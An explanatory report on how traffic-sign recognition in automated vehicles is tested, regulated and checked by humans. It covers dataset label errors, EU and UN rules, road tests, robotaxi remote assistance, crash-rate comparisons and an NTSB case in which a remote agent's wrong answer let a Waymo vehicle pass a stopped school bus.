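Researchers have audited labels for cars and pedestrians more thoroughly, particularly in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes from Karlsruhe. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) estimates that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels are missing or inaccurate. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a study of visual cues that help annotators review labels, reports that researchers corrected 97 KITTI images by hand. They removed 41 of the 566 original boxes and added 430. Nearly all the added boxes were around cars that were distant, largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture.

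The corrected images contain 955 objects. If a detector found exactly those objects and was scored against the original labels, 430 of its correct detections would count as false alarms and its precision would be only 55%. KITTI's official scoring is less strict because it ignores detections in regions that the annotators marked as "don't care".

These rates don't carry over to signs, which have standard shapes and are easier to outline than a half-hidden car. But *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most label errors in KITTI concerned small objects, which is relevant because a car has to read a speed sign while it is still small in the image. The study also shows that an error rate depends on the auditor's rules, since a lenient threshold includes ambiguous potential errors that a strict one leaves out.

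Software can suggest which labels to recheck, but in the pedestrian study it missed up to 66% of the label errors. If 18% of the labels were wrong and reviewers fixed only the third that the software caught, about 12% would still be wrong. The study also found that correcting a dataset with poor-quality annotations may introduce more errors than it removes.

Relabelling can also change which network looks best. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, none of them about driving. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they found that larger networks were better at reproducing the labellers' mistakes. They calculated that a small network would overtake a larger one on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points.

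### Why 1% wrong labels cannot support a claim of 99.9%

Carlton and Eshete recommend that an automated vehicle perform more than ten times better than a human driver. They do not define what this means for sign recognition, but on the German benchmark, a tenth of the average person's error rate would mean an accuracy of 99.88%. A manufacturer might therefore want to show that its classifier is 99.9% accurate.

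Suppose its test set contains 10,000 images and 100 of them have the wrong label. The table shows how four imaginary classifiers would score:

| What the classifier does | True accuracy | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every sign correctly | 100% | 99.0% |
| Misreads 10 of the correctly labelled signs | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Repeats all 100 wrong labels and reads the rest correctly | 99.0% | 100% |
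| Repeats all 100 wrong labels and misreads 100 other signs | 98.0% | 99.0% |

A perfect classifier gets the same score as one that misreads 200 signs. The highest score goes to a classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes, which can easily happen if the same people also labelled the training images under the same instructions.

If *e* is the share of wrong labels and *m* is the share of images on which the classifier disagrees with the label, the true error rate is between |*m* − *e*| and *m* + *e*. With *e* at 1%, a classifier that scores 99.9% on this test set has a true error rate of 0.9% to 1.1%, so its true accuracy is between 98.9% and 99.1%.

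The manufacturer must have people recheck every image on which the classifier and the label disagree, as well as a random sample of those on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would uncover the 100 wrong labels and correct the perfect classifier's score to 100%, but it would leave reviewers nothing to check for the classifier in the third row. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the images on which the two agree have wrong labels, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 of them without finding an error. If they found three errors, they would need a sample of about 7,750.

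This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but the German benchmark contains about 30 images of each physical sign, all with the same label. If the organisers had mislabelled one sign, a perfect classifier would score 0.24 percentage points lower and miss the 99.9% mark.

### What a safety case would have to contain

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the argument relies on human review, it isn't enough to document that trained staff look at doubtful signs. The manufacturer would need evidence on at least the following points:

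- which misreadings reach the reviewer, and which don't because the software is confident or has missed the sign altogether
- how often the reviewer corrects wrong readings and how often they spoil right ones
- how long answers take when the reviewer is busiest
- what the vehicle does while it waits, or if no answer comes.

The manufacturer can test office reviewers by mixing images with known answers into their ordinary work. If the reviewers catch 180 of 200 planted errors, their true success rate is probably between 85% and 94%. The result would overstate their performance if a tenth of the test images contained errors but only one in a thousand did in normal work, because people are worse at noticing rare errors. Evidence about remote assistance would have to come from realistic trials and operating records.

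If a manufacturer's argument relies on an explanation, the manufacturer has to identify who uses the explanation and what they do differently because of it. If engineers use saliency maps, the manufacturer could present faithfulness tests, a list of faults that the maps helped to find, and the error rates before and after the repairs. For a dashboard message, it would need a test in which people noticed wrong speed limits and left correct ones alone. It would have to repeat the tests after a major software update, because a new network may fail on different signs and need different explanations.

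### What the technical standards and the NIST profile ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misreads a faded sign. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring after release. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, which would include a driver relying too heavily on the speed display.

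ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers the data in more detail. It calls for dataset requirements, verification that the data meet them, and an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI component is safe enough. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case for the whole vehicle. It requires an independent assessment and indicators that show whether the safety case still holds once the vehicle is in use. Under all three standards, the manufacturer has to justify its own targets, and no standard sets a maximum rate of wrong labels or a minimum share of misreadings that a reviewer must catch.

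Carlton and Eshete's profile is more specific about people, listing 26 roles from data engineers to the general public. Under the profile, human-factors experts analyse users' tasks and likely errors, auditors from outside the team review the test results, and the organisation documents every point at which the software replaces a human decision. The profile is marked version 0.0 and applies a voluntary framework, so it has no legal force.

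The profile also scores risks by adding a number for likelihood to one for impact. Users' over-reliance on the system scores 5, or "high", compared with 6 for a sign hidden behind a tree and 4 for a damaged or altered sign. Stop signs on school buses also score 5, and Waymo later had to recall software because its vehicles had passed stopped school buses. Carlton and Eshete propose countering over-reliance by comparing the camera's reading with map data and alerting the user when the system detects an error. The map comparison could catch some confident misreadings, but users would get no alert for errors the system misses.

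Carlton and Eshete recommend that the model be "easy to explain and validate", by which they mainly mean well documented. They want engineers to describe the model, its training data and expected outputs, and the reasons for choosing it, in language that other specialists can follow. This documentation would help an auditor, but the recommendation doesn't require anyone to test whether a saliency map is faithful, or whether a driver given an explanation notices a misread sign.

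### European law

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. However, Article 2 exempts vehicles from most of the Act, including Article 14, if they are covered by type-approval law, under which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. Article 109 instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future rules for automated vehicles.

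Those requirements could therefore reach driverless cars through changes to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The AI Act does not itself require carmakers to have a person check sign readings.

The EU sets a numerical pass mark for intelligent speed assistance, which displays the speed limit and either warns a speeding driver or tries to hold the car to the limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total test distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road (urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar roads). The test normally covers 400 km, with at least a quarter on each type of road and at least 15% in darkness. The system may use both its camera and a digital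 map.

A car can therefore pass even if it has the wrong limit for 40 km. The rule counts distance, so it gives little weight to short stretches where a low limit may matter most. If the car misread the limit outside ten schools and each limit applied for 300 m, the errors would add up to 3 km, or 0.75% of the route. One wrong limit on a 30 km stretch of motorway would count ten times as much.

A separate test checks whether the system can recognise signs that are not on its map, such as temporary ones at roadworks. The testers choose at least three different speed-limit signs, and the manufacturer provides documents for the remaining signs in the official catalogue. The system must display the right number no later than two seconds after the car passes each test sign. At 100 km/h, the car is by then 56 m beyond the sign. That delay may be acceptable for a warning but is too long for a car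 that should already have slowed down. If the car passed three signs once each, three correct readings would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 63%.

The pass mark also excludes many of the conditions that cause misreadings. It applies only to completely unobstructed signs without significant damage, and only when there is no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The car must also have a clear view of the sign for at least one second.

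The regulation leaves the final check to the driver, who can override the system or switch it off until the next start. The user instructions must state that the driver remains responsible for observing the actual limit. When the system shows an assumed limit because it has no reading, it must display a question mark beside the number, but a limit it misreads with high confidence appears without one.

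The European Commission also arranged to receive figures on how often drivers observe or override the limits shown, at least every six months for two years from July 2024. These figures don't measure how often the system misreads signs, because a driver may override a correct limit to go faster. The regulation also allows the assistance system to switch off while an automated driving system controls the speed, so the pass mark doesn't necessarily apply to sign recognition in a driverless car.

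### The UN regulation and US proposals

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems in two votes, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. Parties to a 1958 agreement, who recognise one another's vehicle approvals, adopted the rules as a UN regulation. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, adopted the same requirements under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. The rules do not cover driver assistance, which UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has governed since September 2024.

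The new regulation, No. 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months (United Nations notice, 2026). This fits the forecast of an official at the UN forum, who expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. In June, WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that entry into force would take roughly one month.

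Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must monitor its performance in use. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and comply with traffic rules, which in practice includes obeying signs. It must also record safety data. An investigator could use these data to reconstruct a misreading if they include the sign image and the vehicle's reading of it.

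The rules contain no equivalent of the EU's 90%. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, describes an approach based on the safety case instead of a single performance figure. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also reports that further guidance on evidence and the structure of safety cases is due before the forum in November 2026.

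In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which sets a pass mark for sign recognition. The US government voted for the global rules and so agreed to consider them in its own rule-making, but it does not have to adopt them. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers of automated vehicles to prepare a safety case.

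The rules and standards differ in what a manufacturer must produce:

| Rule or standard | Process or document | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Hazard analysis, data checks, testing, monitoring, safety argument | Targets chosen by the manufacturer |
| UL 4600 | Safety case and independent assessment | Indicators chosen by the manufacturer |
| Carlton and Eshete's profile (voluntary) | Assigned roles, risk list, model documentation, audits | "More than 10 times better" than a human driver, without a defined measure |
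| AI Act, Article 14 (not directly applicable to vehicles) | Design that allows effective human oversight | None for the overseer |
| EU speed assistance rules | Technical documentation | Correct limit for 90% of the distance, 80% on each road type |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Audited safety management, safety case, monitoring | At least the level of a competent human driver, with no single figure |
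| SELF DRIVE Act (proposed) | Safety case | No pass mark for sign recognition |

### Does compliance reduce risk?

There are good reasons to regulate the process. Manufacturers can tune their software to a fixed test, and no test drive of practical length contains enough rare failures to measure them. An audit of the process can also reveal causes that can't be seen in a final score. For example, if a supplier's instructions tell annotators to guess illegible digits, the classifier may score very well because it has learned the same guesses. Process rules can also cover new designs before regulators write a test for each one. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) quotes UNECE, the UN body behind the global rules, as saying that common requirements prevent a patchwork of national ones and give manufacturers clarity.

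But a company can follow a process correctly and still not make its vehicles safer. In the earlier referral example, a reviewer who wrongly changed 2% of the correct readings they saw reduced the errors from 100 to 38. If the reviewer had wrongly changed 20%, errors would have risen to 127. Two manufacturers, one with each kind of reviewer, could have identical job descriptions, training records and audit trails. An auditor could tell them apart only by asking for the reviewers' measured error rates, which none of the rules above explicitly requires.

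The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the UN rules but has a similar reservation. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, advocacy director Stefano Ammirati describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

The EU's 90% figure concerns the speed limit that the system determines, but drivers may ignore that limit or switch the system off. To link the figure to risk, regulators would also need to know how much drivers slow down because of the display, and how often a wrong limit leads them to drive too fast. The UN requirement to monitor vehicles in use could provide better evidence about driverless cars, but only if manufacturers record which signs the software misread, whether a person reviewed them and what the vehicle then did.

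## What records from vehicles in use show

The EU approves speed assistance by the share of the distance over which a car shows the right limit, but an error matters most where the limit changes. A British road test in 2026 measured both. Thatcham Research, a vehicle-testing organisation that rates cars for insurers, drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for more than three weeks, covering a little over 4,500 miles. At each change of limit, its testers recorded whether the car displayed the new one. They disregarded delays of up to two seconds, the same allowance as in the EU test, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The results come from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*:

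| Car | Right limit, share of distance | Right limit, share of limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars showed the correct speed limit for more than 90% of the distance driven, although this was not the official approval test. However, the MG showed a wrong limit at about one in four speed-limit changes, and the BMW at about one in ten.

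The gap between the columns also gives a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. If every error began at a change of limit and all stretches between changes were equally long, the wrong number would have stayed on the MG's display for about a third of the stretch and on the BMW's for about a sixth. Either the cars often corrected themselves, perhaps from the map or a repeated sign, and needed no help from a person, or the errors fell mainly on short stretches, where the driver had little time to help.

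These scores are far below the 99% that classifiers reach on cropped photographs of German signs, but they do not measure sign recognition alone. The display can combine the camera's reading with a stored map, so a wrong number may come from an outdated map even when the camera read the sign correctly. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla had trouble in the countryside, where its map data were poorer, and with illuminated LED signs. The magazine's headline claim that cars fail to read road signs 25% of the time is overstated, because the figure applies to the worst of three cars, only where the speed limit changed, and includes errors unrelated to reading signs.

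### How wrong the displayed limits were

The BMW made the fewest errors, but its wrong limits were usually much further from the correct ones than the Tesla's, which tended to be 10 mph too high or too low. A large error, like the one caused by the taped sign in McAfee's test, is easier for a driver to notice but more dangerous if the car acts on it.

All three cars sometimes showed limits that do not exist on British roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that the car may brake or accelerate harshly if such a number reaches the adaptive cruise control. Al-Ani recommends that software filter out any reading outside the limits used in that country. This simple check needs neither human review nor an AI explanation. It would have caught all of these readings, but it would not catch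 a 30 that the car displays as 40.

Thatcham also warns that drivers lose confidence in an inaccurate system and switch it off. This is plausible, and those drivers would lose the correct warnings too. But Thatcham's own staff drove the cars, so the test did not measure how many ordinary drivers notice a wrong limit or how they respond. Al-Ani suggests a pass mark of 90% of limit changes, which only the BMW would have met, and narrowly.

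### What other road tests add

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that awards cars safety stars, has checked speed-limit displays for years. Until recently, its engineers drove each car for 60 miles on mixed roads and tested it on a track, Autocar reports. They rated speed assistance as "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, but the two systems performed differently on Thatcham's longer drive. In its protocol for lorries, Euro NCAP cautions that its speed-limit test is not meant to provide statistically significant evidence. For cars, it is now introducing drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries.

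Earlier tests recorded what the systems could recognise, but not how often they were right. *Updated Euro NCAP tests reveal advances in traffic sign recognition technology* (2019), a summary by the European Transport Safety Council, reports that most systems Euro NCAP tested in 2018 could handle conditional limits, such as the lower limit that applies in rain on French motorways. A car that passes such a test may still miss the sign in traffic.

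*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes several failures that academic researchers found when they drove three cars on public roads. A BMW displayed 80 mph in a 30 mph urban area. It was the only one of the three cars that recognised fixed stop and give-way signs, but it missed a stop sign held by a school crossing guard and classified the guard as a small stationary vehicle in almost half of the encounters. Even when it recognised a stop sign, the driver had to stop the car.

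### Drivers who supervise the car

Road tests count the car's errors, but driver assistance relies on the driver to correct them. In 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation, which combines steering support with adaptive cruise control. They found little evidence that it prevents collisions, though one might expect cars with more assistance to crash less if drivers corrected errors well. Automatic emergency braking, which intervenes without waiting for the driver, has a much better record.

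Insurance data cover large numbers of ordinary drivers, but they rarely show whether the system was on at the time of the crash. Cars with partial automation also tend to be more expensive versions with better headlights and other safety equipment, and different people buy them. The lack of a clear benefit could mean that the systems do not improve safety, or that they prevent some crashes and cause others because drivers pay less attention. Either way, the data do not show how often drivers corrected a misread sign.

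IIHS measured attention more directly in another 2024 study, in which 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, roughly one every three miles. About half of these came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the car to detect. The count is therefore a poor measure of inattention. A car that senses only the force on the steering wheel can warn an attentive driver and fail to warn one who has a hand on the wheel but has not looked at a sign for a minute.

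Some carmakers' systems monitor drivers better than others. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* describes tests of assisted driving in which a Porsche warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel and eventually ended the assistance if the driver did not respond. Euro NCAP judged that the MG ZS Hybrid did not sense the driver's hands reliably, and that its driver monitoring detected fatigue but not distraction. The car also did not lock the driver out of the assistance after repeated warnings. The MG that Thatcham drove had the least accurate speed limits in that test. If it has the same monitoring as the ZS Hybrid, it would also be poorly equipped to detect whether the driver was checking those limits.

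Carmakers are introducing hands-free driving that the driver must still supervise. The German motoring club ADAC sees only limited benefit in it, and its position paper *Freihändiges Fahren mit Fahrerassistenzsystemen (SAE Level 2)* (ADAC, 2025) warns of mode confusion, in which drivers misjudge whether they or the car are responsible. The paper is not a crash study, but its concern applies to signs, because a driver who believes that the car is in charge has no reason to compare the display with the sign at the roadside.

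Official US crash reports may be incomplete, because manufacturers learn of many crashes from data the car transmits. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has asked the US road-safety agency NHTSA whether Tesla's reliance on such data leaves out crashes in which the car had no connection or the impact damaged its communication equipment. If so, the missing crashes could include some of the most severe.

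### How remote assistance works

A robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat, so any human check during the journey usually has to be made remotely. In February 2026, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Their replies describe similar arrangements in different terms. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the role at Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, while its agents do not watch any vehicle continuously.

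Suppose a Waymo vehicle detects cones across its lane and cannot determine whether the road is closed. Its software sends a request, which the system assigns to a free agent who has passed a test for that kind of question. The agent answers the question or suggests a path around the cones. The vehicle compares the suggestion with its current sensor data, then follows or rejects it. The agent returns to a general pool and may next help a different vehicle in another city.

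A Waymo vehicle keeps driving while it waits for an agent to answer its request for help. In Waymo's letter, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, says agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. A Motional vehicle that needs help typically stops or moves very slowly. Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if nobody responds.

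The earlier timings suggest that an answer after several seconds will often come too late for a speed sign. Waymo states that its vehicles resolve most questions themselves. This fits the finding of Groß and colleagues that additional images reduce misreadings, but it does not show that the vehicles resolved the questions correctly. Waymo does not report how often the software's answer was right, or how often the late human answer would have been different.

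Like other forms of referral, remote assistance can miss signs that a vehicle misreads with confidence, because Waymo's agents wait for the vehicle to request help. Waymo says its vehicles sometimes request confirmation even when they could confidently proceed. This could catch some confident errors, but only in situations where engineers have programmed the vehicle to ask.

All seven companies assured Markey that the vehicle would not follow dangerous advice. The assurance is convincing when an agent suggests a path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist in the way, but less so when an agent interprets a sign or signal. The vehicle requests that help because its own interpretation is uncertain, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In one such case, described in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, an agent wrongly told a Waymo vehicle in Austin that a stopped school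 bus had no active signals, and the vehicle passed the bus.

### How remote driving differs

In remote driving, a person elsewhere directly controls the steering, brakes or speed. Of the seven companies, only Tesla confirmed that its staff may do this. In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a vehicle out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to arrive. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph.

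Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a vehicle has stopped next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. The company says it has never used the tool outside training.

Network delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving than for remote assistance. If the picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to return, the car travels 2.7 m at 10 mph and 8 m at 30 mph, before any allowance for the operator's reaction. Limiting remote driving to 2 or 10 mph keeps these distances short. The car must therefore have almost stopped before remote driving can begin, so remote driving has little to do with correcting a misread speed sign.

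### Where the agents work and how long signals take

The details below come from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on them. The delays are one-way signal times and exclude the time a person needs to think.

| Company | Location of agents | One-way network delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median of about 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
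| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Up to 333 ms | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

Markey's office treats the variation in delays as a serious risk because each company has set its own threshold and no federal standard exists. It cites research in which a 300 ms delay made remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. For most questions, the difference in delay between Waymo's centres is minor. At 25 mph, a car travels 2.2 m farther if the signal takes an extra tenth of a second in each direction, but 56 m while a person takes five seconds to answer. Delay matters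 more if the scene changes before the answer arrives, for instance if a bus switches on its lights just after the camera takes the picture.

Markey's office also objects that about half of Waymo's agents hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. Knowledge of local signs matters when an agent has to interpret one, but a licence is at best an indirect measure of that knowledge. Comparing how often agents with and without an American licence answer correctly would be more informative.

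### What 70 agents can and cannot show

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives more than four million miles a week. With about one agent for every 43 vehicles, the agents could not continuously supervise every journey, which supports Waymo's claim that they respond to requests.

The ratio does not measure how often vehicles need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If they were always busy and each answer took 10 seconds, they could answer about one request per mile. If they were busy a tenth of the time and each answer took 30 seconds, they would answer about one every 28 miles. Both answer times fit Waymo's statement that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. Neither estimate includes requests that the vehicle resolves before anyone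 answers.

None of the seven companies disclosed the actual rate, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports. Waymo considers the raw number of requests irrelevant to how well its vehicles drive, and calls the data a trade secret that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. Tesla also cited trade secrets. May Mobility argued that a comparison could mislead because its rate changes quickly and companies count sessions differently.

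Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies have an incentive to hide the figures because they would show how limited the systems are. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that companies that advertise the safety of their vehicles owe the public this information. Its original questions cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had officially reported 21 disengagements (occasions when a person or the system ended automated driving) over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may measure different things, and one person's account cannot establish a rate for the fleet, but outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without a common definition.

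The companies have a point that the number of requests would be easy to misread. A vehicle that often requests help may just be cautious, and one that seldom does may be overconfident. Motional does report that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that the software has improved at passing obstacles. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased, so it doesn't show that vehicles need less help overall.

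For safety, the rate of wrong answers matters more than the rate of requests. Waymo measures how often its agents are correct and how long they take to handle requests, so it has at least some of the figures needed to calculate whether referral reduces errors, but it has not published them. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed an industry code of practice. Like the process rules for sign software, such an audit does not show how often the agents answer correctly in actual driving.

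Markey also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, and Aurora said only that its specialists do not operate the truck. When it published the findings, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill that would set standards for agents' location, qualifications and network delay, and would require reporting. His AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January, would make companies report their mileage and unplanned stops.

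### How robotaxi crash rates compare with those of human drivers

Waymo has published much more about crashes than about remote assistance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo vehicles drove with no one behind the wheel. The researchers divided crashes into eleven types and calculated human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

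eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the differences as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections. The figures for crash types cover only crashes with a reported injury.

These are good reasons to think that Waymo's vehicles crashed less than the average human driver would have on similar roads. But Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, and because serious crashes are rare, the estimate for them is much less certain than the one for injuries in general. The human figures also miss crashes that people do not report to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. However, the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and those in old cars without emergency braking, so a vehicle that crashes less than this average does not necessarily crash less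 than a sober, attentive person in a modern car.

In its letter to Markey, Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over 127 million miles. On its safety website, it reports 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, nearly five times as many as in the peer-reviewed study. Most of these were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. For the website's figures, Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with human rates in the same areas. The additional miles make the estimates more precise, but publishing results on a company website does not replace peer review, and the results still apply only to the cities and conditions in which Waymo has chosen to operate.

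### Why a low crash rate is not evidence for human checks

A low crash rate in a fleet that uses remote assistance does not show that the assistance works, because a Waymo vehicle differs from a human-driven car in many other ways. It has laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, uses detailed maps, has no driver who could be drunk or tired, and operates only where the company permits. Waymo also updates the software repeatedly. Any of these differences could lower the crash rate even if every answer from the remote assistants were useless.

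Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over a certain distance and the robotaxis had 15. If the robotaxis would have had 20 crashes without remote assistance, then it prevented 5. If they would have had 12, then it caused 3 more than it prevented. In both cases, the company could truthfully report 85% fewer crashes than human drivers. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the vehicles would have performed without remote assistance, and all seven companies use some form of it.

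Waymo's account of remote assistance also makes it unlikely to explain most of the difference. McNamara writes that requests are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance, which the vehicle handles itself. Agents could still affect crash risk indirectly, for example by directing a vehicle away from an emergency scene or freeing one that is blocking a lane. Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of automated vehicles, therefore asks in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) whether the vehicle and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Crash rates are suitable evidence for that question, but they cannot show how much each contributes to safety.

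It is also hard to tell from crash records whether explanations make vehicles safer. If engineers use a saliency map to find a weakness in a sign classifier, they will probably also add training images, retrain the network and release it with dozens of other changes. A lower crash rate after the update could come from any of these. The effect of passenger displays is just as hard to isolate, since the vehicle brakes for a pedestrian whether or not the passenger sees the pedestrian on the screen.

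A low crash rate also does not show that the vehicles read signs correctly. A car can exceed the speed limit or run a stop sign many times without hitting anyone, particularly when other road users make way for it. It may also get the right limit from its map after its camera misreads the sign. To find out what the human checks contribute, researchers would need records of each request, the answer, and what the vehicle did next. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, but treats its detailed incident logs as confidential business information.

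## What incident investigations show about human checks

Investigations can sometimes show what remote agents contribute, which fleet-wide crash rates can't. Investigators can obtain video and logs of a single event and question the people involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them, is examining a case in Austin, Texas, in which a remote agent gave a Waymo vehicle a wrong answer about a school bus.

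### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out stop arms, small stop signs hinged to its side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped while the bus displays these signals. The sign is awkward for software to read because it moves with the bus and applies only while the arm is out.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the event on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, no divider and a 35 mph limit. It was a clear, dry morning.

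A Waymo vehicle with nobody on board came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo vehicle. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

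Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and five of them were ordinary cars, presumably with people at the wheel.

### Where the check failed

In Austin, the vehicle had correctly stopped when it requested help. Several of the usual obstacles to referral were absent. The software flagged the situation as uncertain, the car could wait where it was, the answer arrived while the bus was still loading, and the car acted on it, but the answer was wrong.

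In the formula for referral, a reviewer can either fail to correct a wrong reading or change a right one to a wrong one. Which of these the agent did depends on what the vehicle would have done without an answer, which the NTSB does not report. If the vehicle would have waited until the stop arms folded in, the agent caused the violation, and the vehicle would have done better with no human check. If the software already rated "no active signals" as more likely and the vehicle would soon have moved off anyway, the agent only failed to prevent the error.

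The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An agent who overlooked the lights and one who mistook the bus for another kind of bus would both answer "No", and the software could not distinguish the two mistakes. Answers to two separate questions would at least show what the agent had misjudged.

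A wrong "No" is more dangerous than a wrong "Yes" because it sends the vehicle past children who may be about to cross, while a wrong "Yes" only causes a short wait. A designer could therefore require more evidence for a "No", for instance by asking a second agent, although two agents who saw the same poor picture might make the same mistake.

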